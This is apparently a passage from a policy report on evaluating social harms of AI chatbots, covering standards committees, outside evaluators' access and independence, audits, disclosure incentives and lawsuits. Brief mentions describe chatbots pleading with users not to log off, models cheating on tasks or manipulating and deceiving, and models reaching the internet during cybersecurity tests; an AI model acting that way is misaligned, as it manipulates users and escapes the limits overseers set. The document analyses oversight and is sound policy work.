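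But the first standard to arrive was a process rule, which doesn't depend on a new way to measure harm. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reports that Commission representatives attributed the delays largely to a shortage of technical expertise. The European experience shows that a law which relies on standards may have to wait for them, but not that every law has to rely on them.

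As a counterexample, the same regulation bans AI systems that generate sexual images of real people without their consent. The ban covers systems designed for this purpose and systems that foreseeably produce such images and lack "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. Legislators set no benchmark or maximum failure rate. Companies may well dispute what counts as adequate, but the ban can apply before a committee settles the question.

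This approach works best when a single output is plainly harmful. Dependence is a matter of degree and develops in the user, so a ban on "causing dependence" would be much harder to apply. A regulator could instead ban specific practices, such as begging users not to log off, or require companies to report complaints and hours of use. Neither rule would need an agreed scale for measuring dependence, though the reporting rule would need shared definitions of a complaint and an hour of use.

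### Whether early standards lock in poor measures

Poor measures can become entrenched even without formal standards, as the gender-and-occupation tests of social bias did. Waiting for better science before setting a standard may therefore leave a poor measure in place.

Formal adoption can make the problem worse, because companies build their compliance work around a listed standard and have little reason to go beyond it. Committees may also favour measures that are easy to standardise. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that automated scoring creates pressure to choose constructs that a machine can score. For the companion, a committee might settle on counting affectionate phrases because software can do that easily, even though two chatbots can rank in opposite orders on closeness and loss of control.

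Standards differ in how much they restrict later changes to evaluation. A reporting format carries the least risk, because a record of a poor test still shows how the test worked. Batzner and colleagues designed their format so that new versions can add fields without changing old records. A process rule can leave the choice of measure open. A standard test method is riskier, and a pass mark is the riskiest, since companies will design products to meet it. Experts still disagree about what dependence is, so a pass mark for it would be premature, but this disagreement is no reason to delay a common format for reporting the tests that people already run.

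ISO normally reviews its standards every five years, which is a long time for a test of chatbots. It reviews technical specifications, the type of document planned for part 8 of the 42119 series, after three years. In Europe, CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes a temporary measure that lets an AI standard skip its final vote if the earlier consultation goes well. The committee then deals with any comments in the next version, which it starts as soon as the first is out. This gets a standard into use sooner, but the first version may have faults that reviewers have already pointed out.

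### Who sits on the committees

The worry about committees is well founded. MLCommons cites the saying that "standards are made by those in the room" as one reason for taking part in ISO's work. Attending meetings for several years takes staff time that a large company can spare more easily than a charity for lonely people. Reading the results also costs money, since the 21-page report on graded benchmarking sells for 135 Swiss francs.

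The European Ombudsman has examined a formal complaint about participation in European standard-setting. The complainant had asked the Commission about the transparency rules for CEN and CENELEC and the range of experts on their AI committee. The complaint doesn't prove that companies dominated the drafting, and there is some evidence against this. According to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*, the consumer organisation ANEC contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning. ANEC may still have had less influence than companies, because a single consumer group may face dozens of company experts.

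NIST's process is easier to join, because anyone can comment on a draft by email. Civil rights and civil society organisations did so in *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026). However, they were responding to a text that others had written. NIST also said it didn't plan to publish the feedback, so outsiders will find it hard to tell whose comments changed the final version.

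Delaying a shared standard wouldn't solve this problem, because without one each company chooses its own test for its own chatbot, and users and clinicians have even less say than they would on a committee. A better remedy is to pay users and clinicians for their time and expenses, publish the comments on each draft with the committee's replies, and make the finished documents free to read.

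## Access and independence for outside evaluators

Outside evaluators may be unable to run a test even when a committee agrees that it is a good one. They depend on the company that makes the chatbot, which decides which version they see and keeps the records of how people use it. This dependence gives the company influence over what they study and publish.

### Degrees of access

How much an evaluator can learn about a companion chatbot depends on what the company shares.

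| Access | What the evaluator gets | What it can reveal | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public interface | The product as any user sees it | Whether the chatbot pleads with users to stay | How often it does so in real use |
| Research interface | Fixed versions, adjustable settings, sometimes fewer safeguards | Whether the pleading comes from the model, the memory or the system prompt | How often it does so in real use |
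| Internal data | Usage logs, complaints, results of the company's own experiments | How many users show signs of dependence, and whether an update changed that | Why the company released the update |
| Staff and records | Interviews, minutes, contracts | Whether managers knew about the dependence and what they did | What happens in users' lives away from the app |

Evaluators need only the public interface when the output itself is the harm, as with a slur or a stereotyped image. A university team can also run a randomised trial on an app that anyone can download, but it needs a research interface to be sure the version doesn't change during the trial. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), some testers received models with fewer safeguards, and others could read the chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it replies.

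Access to staff and records is rarer. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, had some of this access when it reviewed a pilot risk report from Anthropic in 2025. It saw internal documents, received written answers to its questions and interviewed key employees.

Evaluators may have deep access of one kind and lack another. For example, they may be able to read a model's private reasoning but not customers' chat histories, which a study of dependence would need. They also need access for long enough to finish a study. In a 2025 survey, the Future of Life Institute asked companies for the longest continuous access that any outside evaluator had before a release, and the top option was "more than five weeks". A twelve-week trial of dependence would take more than twice that minimum.

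### What only the developer can supply

Some harms, such as those from energy use, are almost impossible to detect from a chatbot's replies. Researchers can measure an open model's energy use on their own machines, but for a closed model they have to guess the hardware and how many requests it handles at once. If a reply takes between 0.2 and 2 watt-hours (invented figures) and a companion chatbot sends 50 million replies a day, it uses between 10 and 100 megawatt-hours daily. The company could get the actual figure from its meters and bills.

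The working conditions of people who label training data, and of moderators who read disturbing conversations, are also hard for outside evaluators to see. An evaluator would want contracts, pay rates, hours of exposure to violent material, and figures on sick leave. Public disclosures can be much more general. In Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, OpenAI's answer on how it acquires data includes crawling the internet and licensing data from third parties. This covers where the data comes from but not the conditions of the people who work on it. Workers can describe their conditions themselves, but without a list of the developer's contractors, outsiders can't tell whether the workers who come forward are typical.

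Usage logs are the most important of these records for evaluating a harm like dependence. Chat histories donated by users are only a partial substitute, because no one but the company has records for all users. Even complete logs don't show whether a user has stopped seeing friends, so the most informative study would link the logs to surveys of consenting users, which requires the company and the evaluator to cooperate.

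### Who controls the evaluation

An evaluator's independence depends on four things:

- who pays for the work
- who chooses the questions
- who decides what the evaluator may publish
- whether the company can cut the evaluator off.

Suppose the maker of the AI companion pays an outside firm to study users' dependence on it. The firm chooses its own questions and sees every log and document, but has no right to publish.

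The work could still help the company, which may learn about a problem and fix it, but it is close to worthless as evidence for anyone else. If 20 companies commission such studies, 12 might find little dependence and 8 might find a lot. If the companies release only the favorable reports, the public sees 12 studies that all agree. Outsiders can't tell why a company stays silent, just as they can't tell why providers opted out of AILuminate.

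For the public, the firm's right to publish seems to matter more than who pays it. If an independent fund paid the firm, the eight bad reports would still be secret, whereas a right to publish would help a great deal even if the company went on paying. But a firm that expects to lose next year's access may soften its report without being asked, so the right to publish depends on protecting that access. A firm with neither is better described as a consultant than as a third-party evaluator.

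The contract excerpts that OpenAI published in 2025 come fairly close to this case. OpenAI offers to pay all its assessors, though some decline, and payment never depends on the results. Assessors need written approval before they publish. One excerpt treats the assessor's work and the terms of the contract as confidential. Another exempts non-commercial research on versions already available to the public. OpenAI says it reviews reports for confidentiality and accuracy, and several assessors have published detailed reports after this review. But readers can't know which reports never got permission.

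### The commitments of autumn 2026

In September 2026, the heads of several leading AI companies called for embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. Companies also signed a White House accord in which they pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026).

More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations responded with an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They want companies to:

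- choose evaluators that have no other significant business with them and keep full editorial control
- embed several organisations with different expertise
- let evaluators publish findings and evidence, subject only to time-limited redactions for reasons such as privacy and security
- protect them from retaliation, including lawsuits and loss of funding
- give them the access of highly privileged employees.

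The last condition makes an exception for customers' sensitive data. The exception is sensible for most risks, but it also covers a lonely person's conversations with an AI companion. A company could therefore meet all five conditions and still withhold the evidence an evaluator needs to study dependence.

On the day the letter appeared, Anthropic named the consultancy Accenture as an embedded evaluator. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years, according to *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026). *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that Accenture is already the largest user of Anthropic's coding tool, so the arrangement seems hard to reconcile with the letter's first condition. Anthropic pays for the evaluation directly. It concedes that pooled or government funding would be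 better but says neither exists yet. In October, Anthropic also gave a team from METR access similar to an employee's.

OpenAI followed in November with four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access" in September. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, gets six weeks with a handful of models. It takes no payment beyond computing costs, equipment and workspace, but OpenAI approves its staff and decides on any request for more access.

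Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the programme as a voluntary step but thinks it falls short of Altman's promise. He also considers Goodfire's role closer to contract work, since its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

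None of these assessments appears to be about dependence. The closest is Transluce's, which will examine how well OpenAI's internal tests measure manipulation, along with deception and models' tendency to cheat on tasks.

### Whether access produces evidence

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) raises the question of how to ensure that evaluators' access leads to useful results. An evaluator can spend months in a company's offices and still use a poor measure of dependence. Even if the measure is sound, readers may never see the results.

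METR's work at Anthropic is the best test so far. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Much of that evidence was open to more than one interpretation, so readers have to trust METR's judgement on evidence they might have interpreted differently. Still, according to NPR, the report raised concern among researchers about how close companies are to AI that builds its own successors.

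An earlier METR review had a better outcome despite stricter terms, which allowed Anthropic to veto it altogether. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) reports that Anthropic removed nothing and that the reviewers' conclusions didn't change. The terms of the recent arrangements differ mostly in what an evaluator may tell readers about the parts withheld from them.

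| Arrangement | The company's power over publication | What readers can learn about it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 2025 contracts | Written approval, with some exceptions | Little, if the terms are confidential |
| METR's review of Anthropic's risk report | Veto or redaction | That Anthropic had these rights and removed nothing |
| METR's assessment of Anthropic's research | Redaction of any non-public information | Which important evidence is missing, in general terms |
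| Apollo's pilot at OpenAI | Redaction of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | How the redactions affect the conclusions |
| Transluce's pilot at OpenAI | Redaction, and no results on models used only inside OpenAI | Which requests for access OpenAI refused, and whether restrictions affected the conclusions |

The right to describe a gap in a report is very useful, because without it readers may not know whether information was withheld or there was nothing to report. Apollo's terms, which Mowshowitz quotes, apply the same idea to interviews. Apollo can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, but it can tell readers when OpenAI declines to confirm something. Transluce will also give an unredacted version of its report to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's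 board, so at least one body with some authority will see all of it.

Joe Bak-Coleman doubts that such terms make an evaluator independent. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), he criticizes AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for third-party evaluations, which Transluce will use to document its conditions. He argues that the standard's employment check misses people who recently left an AI company or have a job offer from one, and that an evaluator's donors may hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. He adds that the standard cannot stop a company from using future access as leverage.

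Longer cooling-off periods and a few more questions on a form could probably fix the gaps in disclosure. They seem unlikely to fix the problem of future access, because a company could still decline to invite a critic back. That gives the company leverage over evaluators, and Transluce's pilot shows how such leverage could arise without bad faith. Transluce hopes for broader access in early 2027, but the details are still open and its report on the pilot comes first. The leverage would go away only if someone other than the company chose the evaluators, or if a law guaranteed their access.

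### Security, privacy and cost

Companies have real reasons to limit outside evaluators' access. Anthropic argues that some safety information could help malicious actors and that other information, such as training details, is commercially sensitive. Evaluators can also create security risks. In March 2026 attackers stole a key that METR used to run public models, and in May others probed its systems. METR (2026) believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive but treated both incidents as near misses. OpenAI has described incidents in which its models reached the public internet during outside cybersecurity tests. The UK's AI Security Institute had deliberately enabled internet access in one case, but the testing firm Irregular had meant to keep its tests isolated.

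These incidents are a good argument for strict controls on unreleased models and on versions without safeguards. They have little bearing on a study of the companion, which needs neither. The danger in that study is to privacy, since leaked intimate conversations would hurt the people it is meant to protect. A company could let evaluators run their analysis on its own machines and take away only totals, or have a model summarise conversations so that nobody reads them. If a model writes summaries, evaluators would need to check them against a sample of real conversations from users who had agreed to it.

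The cost of hosting outside evaluators is a stronger objection for small firms than for large ones. A company that can budget a billion dollars for evaluation can afford office space for six evaluators. A start-up with four engineers and a popular companion app may not be able to spare anyone to prepare the data, and a requirement designed for Anthropic could put it out of business. Exporting a standard set of usage figures would cost the start-up far less than hosting evaluators.

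### Researchers without an invitation

Embedded evaluation is open only to people a company lets in. Most academics and journalists have only ordinary accounts, and the company's terms of service may forbid the tests they want to run, such as provoking the chatbot into harmful replies.

Some researchers have held back from evaluating AI systems because they feared that companies would suspend their accounts or sue them. Companies' own programmes for researchers are a poor substitute for independent access because the company picks the participants. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor, Klyman et al., 2024) proposes that companies promise not to sue researchers (a legal safe harbour) or suspend their accounts (a technical safe harbour) for research done in good faith that follows established rules for disclosing findings. To keep abusers from claiming the same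 protection, a university or another trusted body could vet researchers in advance, or the company could offer an independent appeal after a suspension.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), a follow-up by Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, proposes coordinated flaw disclosure for AI systems. Software security has established routines for reporting flaws, but AI researchers often have nowhere to send a report, and a flaw in one company's model may affect several others. Under the proposal, a researcher would fill in a standard form with the system's version, the steps to reproduce the problem and the likely harm. Companies would run disclosure programmes that accept more than security bugs, and a shared centre would send each report to every developer it might concern.

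This would work well for a chatbot that pleads with users to stay, because anyone can reproduce the pleading. It suits gradual dependence much less, because there is no single exchange to attach to the form. The timing of disclosure should also differ. Security researchers keep a flaw quiet until the company has fixed it so that criminals can't exploit it, but nobody can exploit a manipulative goodbye message that way, and an early warning would help users protect themselves.

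Adoption has been partial. According to Longpre and colleagues, OpenAI widened its existing promise to security researchers to include academic research on model safety after seeing a draft of the 2024 proposal, though the scope remained unclear. Signatories to the EU's code of practice agree not to retaliate, legally or technically, against independent external evaluators who meet certain conditions, such as not misusing user data. But that promise is part of the code's rules on systemic risk, so it would do little to protect a student who tests a small companion app. In the United States, the Copyright Office declined in 2024 to recommend exempting AI safety research from the law against breaking digital locks, reasoning that obstacles such as account suspensions didn't stem from that law.

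### Audit levels

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose audits that are more formal than embedded pilots or uninvited research. Auditors would verify leading developers' safety and security claims and compare the developers' practices with company policies, regulations and industry best practice. Four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) would indicate how much confidence an audit deserves.

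| Level | What distinguishes it | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The best of current practice; relies more on information from the company | Proposed baseline for all frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's word, a view of the whole organisation | Near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | Takes fewer of the company's assumptions for granted | Not yet feasible |
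| AAL-4 | Can rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

The audits nominally cover social harms. One of their four risk categories is "emergent social phenomena", such as addiction to AI and the facilitation of self-harm. The other three are deliberate misuse, unintended system behaviour, and information security. Energy use and the working conditions of data labellers don't fit easily into any of the four.

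Auditing for dependence faces two further obstacles. An auditor who compares a company with its own policies has little to check if the company has no policy on dependence, and there is hardly any agreed best practice to use instead. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be able to define their own measures, which would help. The second obstacle is that the levels rate how far readers can trust the auditor's findings about the company, not what happens to users. An AAL-4 audit could establish that the company hasn't tampered with its logs, but not whether the chatbot made its heavy users lonelier.

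The proposal also covers only frontier developers, whose systems are at most a year behind the best. It would probably not cover a small firm that builds a companion app on someone else's model, even if the app caused more dependence than the model maker's own chatbot.

Brundage and colleagues' proposed rules for auditors are more useful for social harms. The rules would require auditors to disclose financial ties and to wait before moving between auditing and industry, in either direction. Standard terms of engagement would stop companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor. Findings would also expire automatically when the facts behind them change. For an AI companion, a new memory feature could be enough to invalidate last month's clean report.

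### Mandatory audits

So far nearly all of this depends on companies' goodwill. CalMatters' *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that California and dozens of countries want to make AI audits mandatory, and that lawmakers are still learning about the pitfalls. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required yearly third-party audits of developers of the largest models, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. An earlier version of SB 243, a 2025 state law on companion chatbots, required regular outside audits, but lawmakers removed that requirement before passing the bill.

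The EU's Digital Services Act is a working precedent, though its audit rules cover only online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These companies must pay for an independent audit every year and assess risks that include serious harm to people's mental well-being. Auditors may not accept fees that depend on the result, and may not have sold related services to the company in the previous 12 months. The company still chooses its auditor, so it keeps some leverage over them. Most companion apps are too small or the wrong type of service to fall under these rules.

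A mandate also creates demand for auditors before anyone has settled who is qualified. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, notes doubts about the state of the science and the field's independence. If a law required audits next year, companies could satisfy it by hiring the least rigorous auditors. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose an accreditation programme for auditors, overseen by a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw accreditation, modelled on the US board that oversees company auditors.

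Licensing evaluators could make social harms harder to assess. If the entry requirements centre on cybersecurity and machine learning, the clinicians and user groups who know most about dependence won't qualify. Brundage and colleagues propose accreditation in tiers with specialties, which could let a team of psychologists qualify to audit an AI companion's effects on its users without first proving that they can keep an unreleased model secure.

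## Incentives to evaluate and publish

Accredited auditors can't do much for the public if companies have no reason to hire them or publish their findings. Most AI developers publish little about social harms.

### What developers publish

Reuel and colleagues compared what developers report about their own models with what others report about those models. The 2026 version of their study covers 186 reports released with a model and 248 later sources, such as papers and leaderboards. They finished searching in October 2025, so the study covers none of today's leading models.

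For each of seven topics, a report got a score for detail:

- 0 for no evaluation
- 1 for a vague mention, such as a claim to have checked for bias
- 2 for concrete results with little about the method
- 3 for enough detail to understand the results and put them in context.

Developers' own reporting scored 0.77 on average and third-party evaluations scored 2.64, but this comparison exaggerates the difference. A developer gets a 0 for every topic its release report leaves out, while third parties seem to enter the data only when they have evaluated something. A rough calculation from the study's counts suggests that the developers' average would be about 1.8 without those zeros. Developers still give less detail than third parties on the topics they cover, but more than half of the gap comes from topics they skip.

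| Topic | Release reports with nothing on it | Third-party results |
|---|---|---|
| Bias and stereotypes | 67% | 465 |
| Sensitive content, such as hate speech | 50% | 1,388 |
| Unequal performance across groups | 65% | 386 |
| Environmental costs | 59% | 154 |
| Privacy | 83% | 162 |
| Financial costs | 54% | 164 |
| Data and moderation labour | 92% | 0 |

Only 15 of the 186 release reports (8.06%) included anything about the people who label data and moderate content. Third parties had no results on this topic, so they can't make up for what developers leave out.

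Reporting on environmental impact has become much less detailed. The average score for models released in the third quarter of 2022 was 2.25, compared with 0.18 three years later. Reuel and colleagues also found that reporting on bias has become less detailed. Meta, for example, described its bias tests in detail for its OPT model and the first two Llama models, but only vaguely for its most recent release. The decline in bias reporting is less steady. The average score was 0.32 in the second quarter of 2025 and 1.09 in the next, and some quarters include only a handful of models.

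Some evaluation results come out only after a model's release. OpenAI published fairness results for GPT-3.5 about a year and a half after releasing it, and by then many customers had chosen the model.

### Developers' reasons

The team also interviewed ten people about why developers report so little. Seven worked for companies or nonprofits, and the other three were a PhD student, a university evaluator and a member of a civil society organisation.

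One company employee said that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us." The same person said the company downplays bias in the current political climate. Another called the environment a "touchy subject" on which companies report nothing because they don't want to look bad. By contrast, the university evaluator said companies pay attention to toxic content because their risk managers already see it as a threat to the company's reputation.

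Interviewees mentioned practical obstacles, including a shortage of research staff and the time it takes to design a new kind of evaluation. Developers who are willing to evaluate may also lack the data. For example, some computing providers won't reveal the zip code of their data centre, which makes environmental effects harder to estimate.

The interviewees all lived in Europe or North America, and the team found them through its own contacts. Their explanations fit the pattern in the reports, but they can't show how common each reason is. The scores measure how much detail a report gives, not the quality of the evaluation. The study covers general models and leaves out effects on users, so it can't show how many makers of companion chatbots test for emotional dependence.

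### Why silence doesn't give companies away

According to a well-known economic argument, companies can be expected to publish their results without government pressure. *Certification Design with Common Values* traces the argument to several papers from 1978 to 1981. Suppose five companies make companion chatbots, and 1%, 2%, 3%, 4% and 5% of their respective users become dependent. Each company knows its own figure, but buyers know only the range.

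If nobody publishes, buyers expect 3% from every chatbot, so the company with 1% can do better by publishing. The average for the other four is then 3.5%, so the company with 2% publishes too. That raises the average for the rest to 4%, and the company with 3% follows. Eventually only the worst company is silent, and buyers can infer from its silence that it is the worst. Economists call this process "unraveling".

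One premise is that every company knows its own figure. *Certification Design with Common Values* cites Dye (1985), who showed that sellers with bad results can hide among sellers who have no results. If the example also includes five companies that have never tested for dependence, with an average rate of 3%, the companies with 1%, 2% and 3% still publish, but the other two now stay silent. Buyers can't distinguish these two from the five that never tested, so they expect a rate of about 3.4% from each of the seven, which is lower than either silent company's real rate. Since few companies seem to test for dependence, the premise is probably far from true for companion chatbots.

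Buyers also have to be suspicious of silence. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this in a laboratory game in which some players had information they could reveal to others. These players disclosed good news but withheld bad news, whereas unraveling would have led all but those with the worst news to disclose. Many of the players receiving the information weren't suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. People who download a companion app get very little such feedback, and may not know that anyone can test for dependence.

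A column on VoxEU concludes that policymakers should help customers understand what a company's silence means. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes contracts that could help. They let a developer block an evaluator's findings but still require publication of the assessment's purpose and dates. Readers wouldn't learn the result, but they could distinguish the company from one that had never tested, because they would know that someone had looked for dependence and that the company had kept the findings private.

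Even a company with a good result may not gain from publishing it. Hotz and Xiao show that when products have several features and customers want different things, more information can make customers quicker to switch, which forces companies to compete harder on price. A high-quality company may therefore prefer silence even if disclosure is free. Social harms also often fall on people who are not the buyers, and a customer may not care what a chatbot's maker pays its data labellers. Even users who are harmed themselves may not object, since a lonely user may enjoy the features that make a chatbot hard to give up.

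The argument also assumes that buyers can trust what a company publishes. If each company chooses its own test, a company whose product has a dependence rate of 5% can look for an easier test instead of publishing nothing.

Companies may also worry about how competitors will respond to what they publish. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) presents a theoretical model of AI laboratories in which a verified warning about a dangerous capability also gives rivals evidence of how advanced the laboratory is. Some rivals respond by speeding up their own research, which hurts advanced laboratories most, so those laboratories withhold warnings more often. This seems less of a problem for findings about user dependence, since evidence of harm reveals little about a company's research. But if a report showed that daily reminders keep users hooked, an unscrupulous rival could add them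 to its own product.

In *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, the economists Dranove and Jin (2010) start from the observation that sellers do not all disclose quality voluntarily, although the theory of "unraveling" predicts that they will. They ask whether governments should therefore make disclosure compulsory.

### A simple model of the decision

A company's decision to test a product and publish the result depends on roughly five quantities. It goes ahead if

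B + qF > C + L

where B is the gain from buyers who value the information, F is the penalty for staying silent, q is the chance of having to pay that penalty, C is the cost of testing, and L is the expected loss from a bad result.

The following figures are purely illustrative. Suppose that B is $0.3 million, C is $0.5 million, L is $2 million and q is 10%. The company publishes if 0.3 + 0.1F > 2.5, so the penalty has to exceed $22 million. If a safe harbour for companies that disclose in good faith halves L, the penalty has to exceed only $12 million. Other changes have similar effects:

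| Change | Penalty needed |
|---|---|
| None | $22 million |
| A public grant covers the cost of testing (C = 0) | $17 million |
| A safe harbour halves the expected loss (L = 1) | $12 million |
| Better enforcement doubles the chance of a penalty (q = 20%) | $11 million |
| A government contract increases the gain from buyers (B = 1.5) | $10 million |

A start-up worth $5 million can't lose more than $5 million, so none of these changes alone would give it enough incentive. If the grant, the safe harbour and the better enforcement were combined, the penalty would need to exceed only $3.5 million.

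The formula treats testing and publishing as one decision, but a company can test first and decide later whether to publish. Suppose the expected loss of $2 million comes from a 20% chance of losing $10 million. The company will publish a good result because it loses nothing by doing so. Publishing a bad result costs $10 million and brings in no buyers, so the company will do it only if the penalty exceeds $100 million. A penalty of $50 million would persuade a company to commit to publishing before the test, but not to publish a bad result afterwards. This is a good reason to have companies register a test publicly before they run it.

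### Disclosure laws

A law that made companies publish all their test results would stop them from hiding bad ones, but it might also reduce testing. Polinsky and Shavell (2006) explain why in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*. A company that can advertise good results and withhold bad ones has more reason to pay for tests than one that must publish everything. Mandatory disclosure can therefore lead companies to test less and learn less about their products. Polinsky and Shavell conclude that either mandatory or voluntary disclosure could be better for society.

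The problem is smaller if the company already has the information. Developers have bills for energy or computing, and contracts with the firms that label their data, so they can't avoid a duty to report these figures by failing to run a test. Environmental reporting has declined even though developers know how to do it, which is evidence that voluntary disclosure can disappear when it becomes awkward. Energy and labour therefore seem the best places for a disclosure law to start.

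A company may not know whether its product makes users emotionally dependent until it runs a study. A law would have to require both the study and its publication, and describe the study in enough detail that the company couldn't choose a trivial one.

There is little direct evidence on whether such laws would change what AI developers do. One of Reuel and colleagues' interviewees listed regulation among the reasons to run evaluations, which supports the idea, but that is one person's account. Another wanted governments to work with technical experts who don't all come from companies, so that the industry wouldn't write its own rules.

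### Procurement and insurance

Governments can also use their power as customers. Brundage and colleagues propose that governments require audits before buying AI services for high-stakes sectors such as health and defence. They see this as a middle path between doing nothing and regulating the whole industry. In the model, a large contract raises B, and a company that wants the contract might publish even without the threat of a penalty.

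This would work best for products that governments buy. A health service that wanted to offer a companion chatbot to isolated patients could insist on a trial of whether patients become dependent on it, and on the right to publish the results. A company that sells subscriptions to teenagers has no government contract to lose. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that not all developers sell to governments. Their proposal is based on reasoning about incentives, not on cases in which procurement has changed a developer's behaviour.

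Insurance could create incentives for more companies. If insurers charged less to cover chatbots with good test results, businesses would save money by choosing them, and developers would have a reason to test. It is often unclear who carries the risk. Brundage and colleagues report that some insurers have started to exclude harms from AI, while others sell special policies for them. Exclusions often need government approval, so Brundage and colleagues want governments to decide quickly on insurers' requests, and to require the leading developers they buy from to have explicit coverage of AI risks.

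Insurers care only about harms that lead to claims. A business that loses money because of a chatbot's mistake may sue, but someone who becomes dependent on a chatbot and gradually stops seeing friends probably won't. Insurers would also need data on how often dependence occurs and what it costs, which hardly anyone has. Brundage and colleagues themselves expect insurance to work better for the ordinary risks of using AI than for the deeply uncertain risks of developing the most advanced models. Insurance is unlikely to do much about dependence until courts start awarding damages for it.

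### Lawsuits

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of eight US states sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT reinforces delusions, gives dangerous medical advice and coaches people to harm themselves or others. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) reports that the states also accuse OpenAI of misleading people into thinking that ChatGPT undergoes adequate safety testing. According to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), they allege that the company failed to disclose known risks adequately. OpenAI points to its parental controls, break reminders and protections for younger users.

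*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) explains that the suits rest mainly on consumer protection law, so they may depend on whether OpenAI told the truth about its product. The same approach has already worked against Meta. A jury in New Mexico imposed $375 million in penalties because Meta had told the public that its platforms were safe for children when, the state argued, it knew they weren't. In August 2026 a judge ordered another $567 million in relief. That month Meta also agreed to settle with nearly every state for up to $18 billion and to strengthen its safety measures for children.

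With the illustrative figures above, a $942 million penalty would make publication worthwhile if the chance of having to pay it were more than about 0.23%. But Meta's penalty was for misleading the public, not for staying silent. A company can avoid that kind of penalty by publishing honest results or by making no claims about safety.

Lawsuits about known risks may even discourage testing, since a company that has never tested for dependence knows less about it. Polinsky and Shavell find the same trade-off between disclosure and testing when companies are liable only for negligence. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm its product causes however careful it was, so it gains nothing by concealing a risk. The eight states also argue that the harms were foreseeable. If courts accept that a company should have tested for a foreseeable harm, ignorance will be a weaker defence.

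Companies could also use evaluations to defend themselves in court. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* expects OpenAI to argue that the people harmed were in crisis long before they used ChatGPT. A randomised trial could provide evidence for or against this argument, so a company that expected to be sued and believed its product was safe would have a reason to run one.

Litigation is slow, however. The states' case against Meta began in 2023 and took about three years to settle. Fortune notes that all the allegations against OpenAI may concern events before August 2026, when the company introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers. The states reply that it is far from clear that the current version is less dangerous. A court may judge a product that no longer exists, although the case could still influence how companies test future products.

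### A safe harbour for companies that disclose

If a published test result can become evidence in a lawsuit, a company's lawyers will probably advise against publishing it. Reuel and colleagues therefore suggest protecting companies that report in good faith. This protection would be separate from the safe harbour for outside researchers.

A broad liability shield might protect any company that publishes a safety report from any claim about its product. The maker of an AI companion could then publish a weak study, carry on as before, and leave dependent users with no way to get compensation. Brundage and colleagues warn against giving companies such a shield in return for a shallow audit, which they think would leave almost everyone worse off.

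A narrower version could reduce fines for a problem that the company found and reported itself. To qualify, the company might have to register the test in advance, publish the whole result and fix the problem by a deadline. Users could still sue for harm, and the protection would end if the company did nothing about the problem. Brundage and colleagues propose similar conditions for researchers and auditors, who would have to show in a dispute that they had followed the rules.

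Even a well-designed safe harbour can't stop customers from leaving after a bad result. If $1.5 million of the $2 million expected loss came from lost customers and $0.5 million from legal risk, removing all the legal risk would lower the necessary penalty from $22 million to $17 million. The earlier example, which halved L, may therefore be optimistic. Industry-wide reporting rules would help, because customers are less likely to leave one company over a problem they can see in all its competitors. In its response to the states, OpenAI also asked for industry-wide policies.

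### Public funding and academic credit

Public funders can pay for tests that no company wants to buy. Reuel and colleagues found that most third-party evaluations concern popular models from the United States, followed by Chinese ones. Funders could correct this imbalance by paying for evaluations of smaller companion apps, or of models in languages that few evaluators speak.

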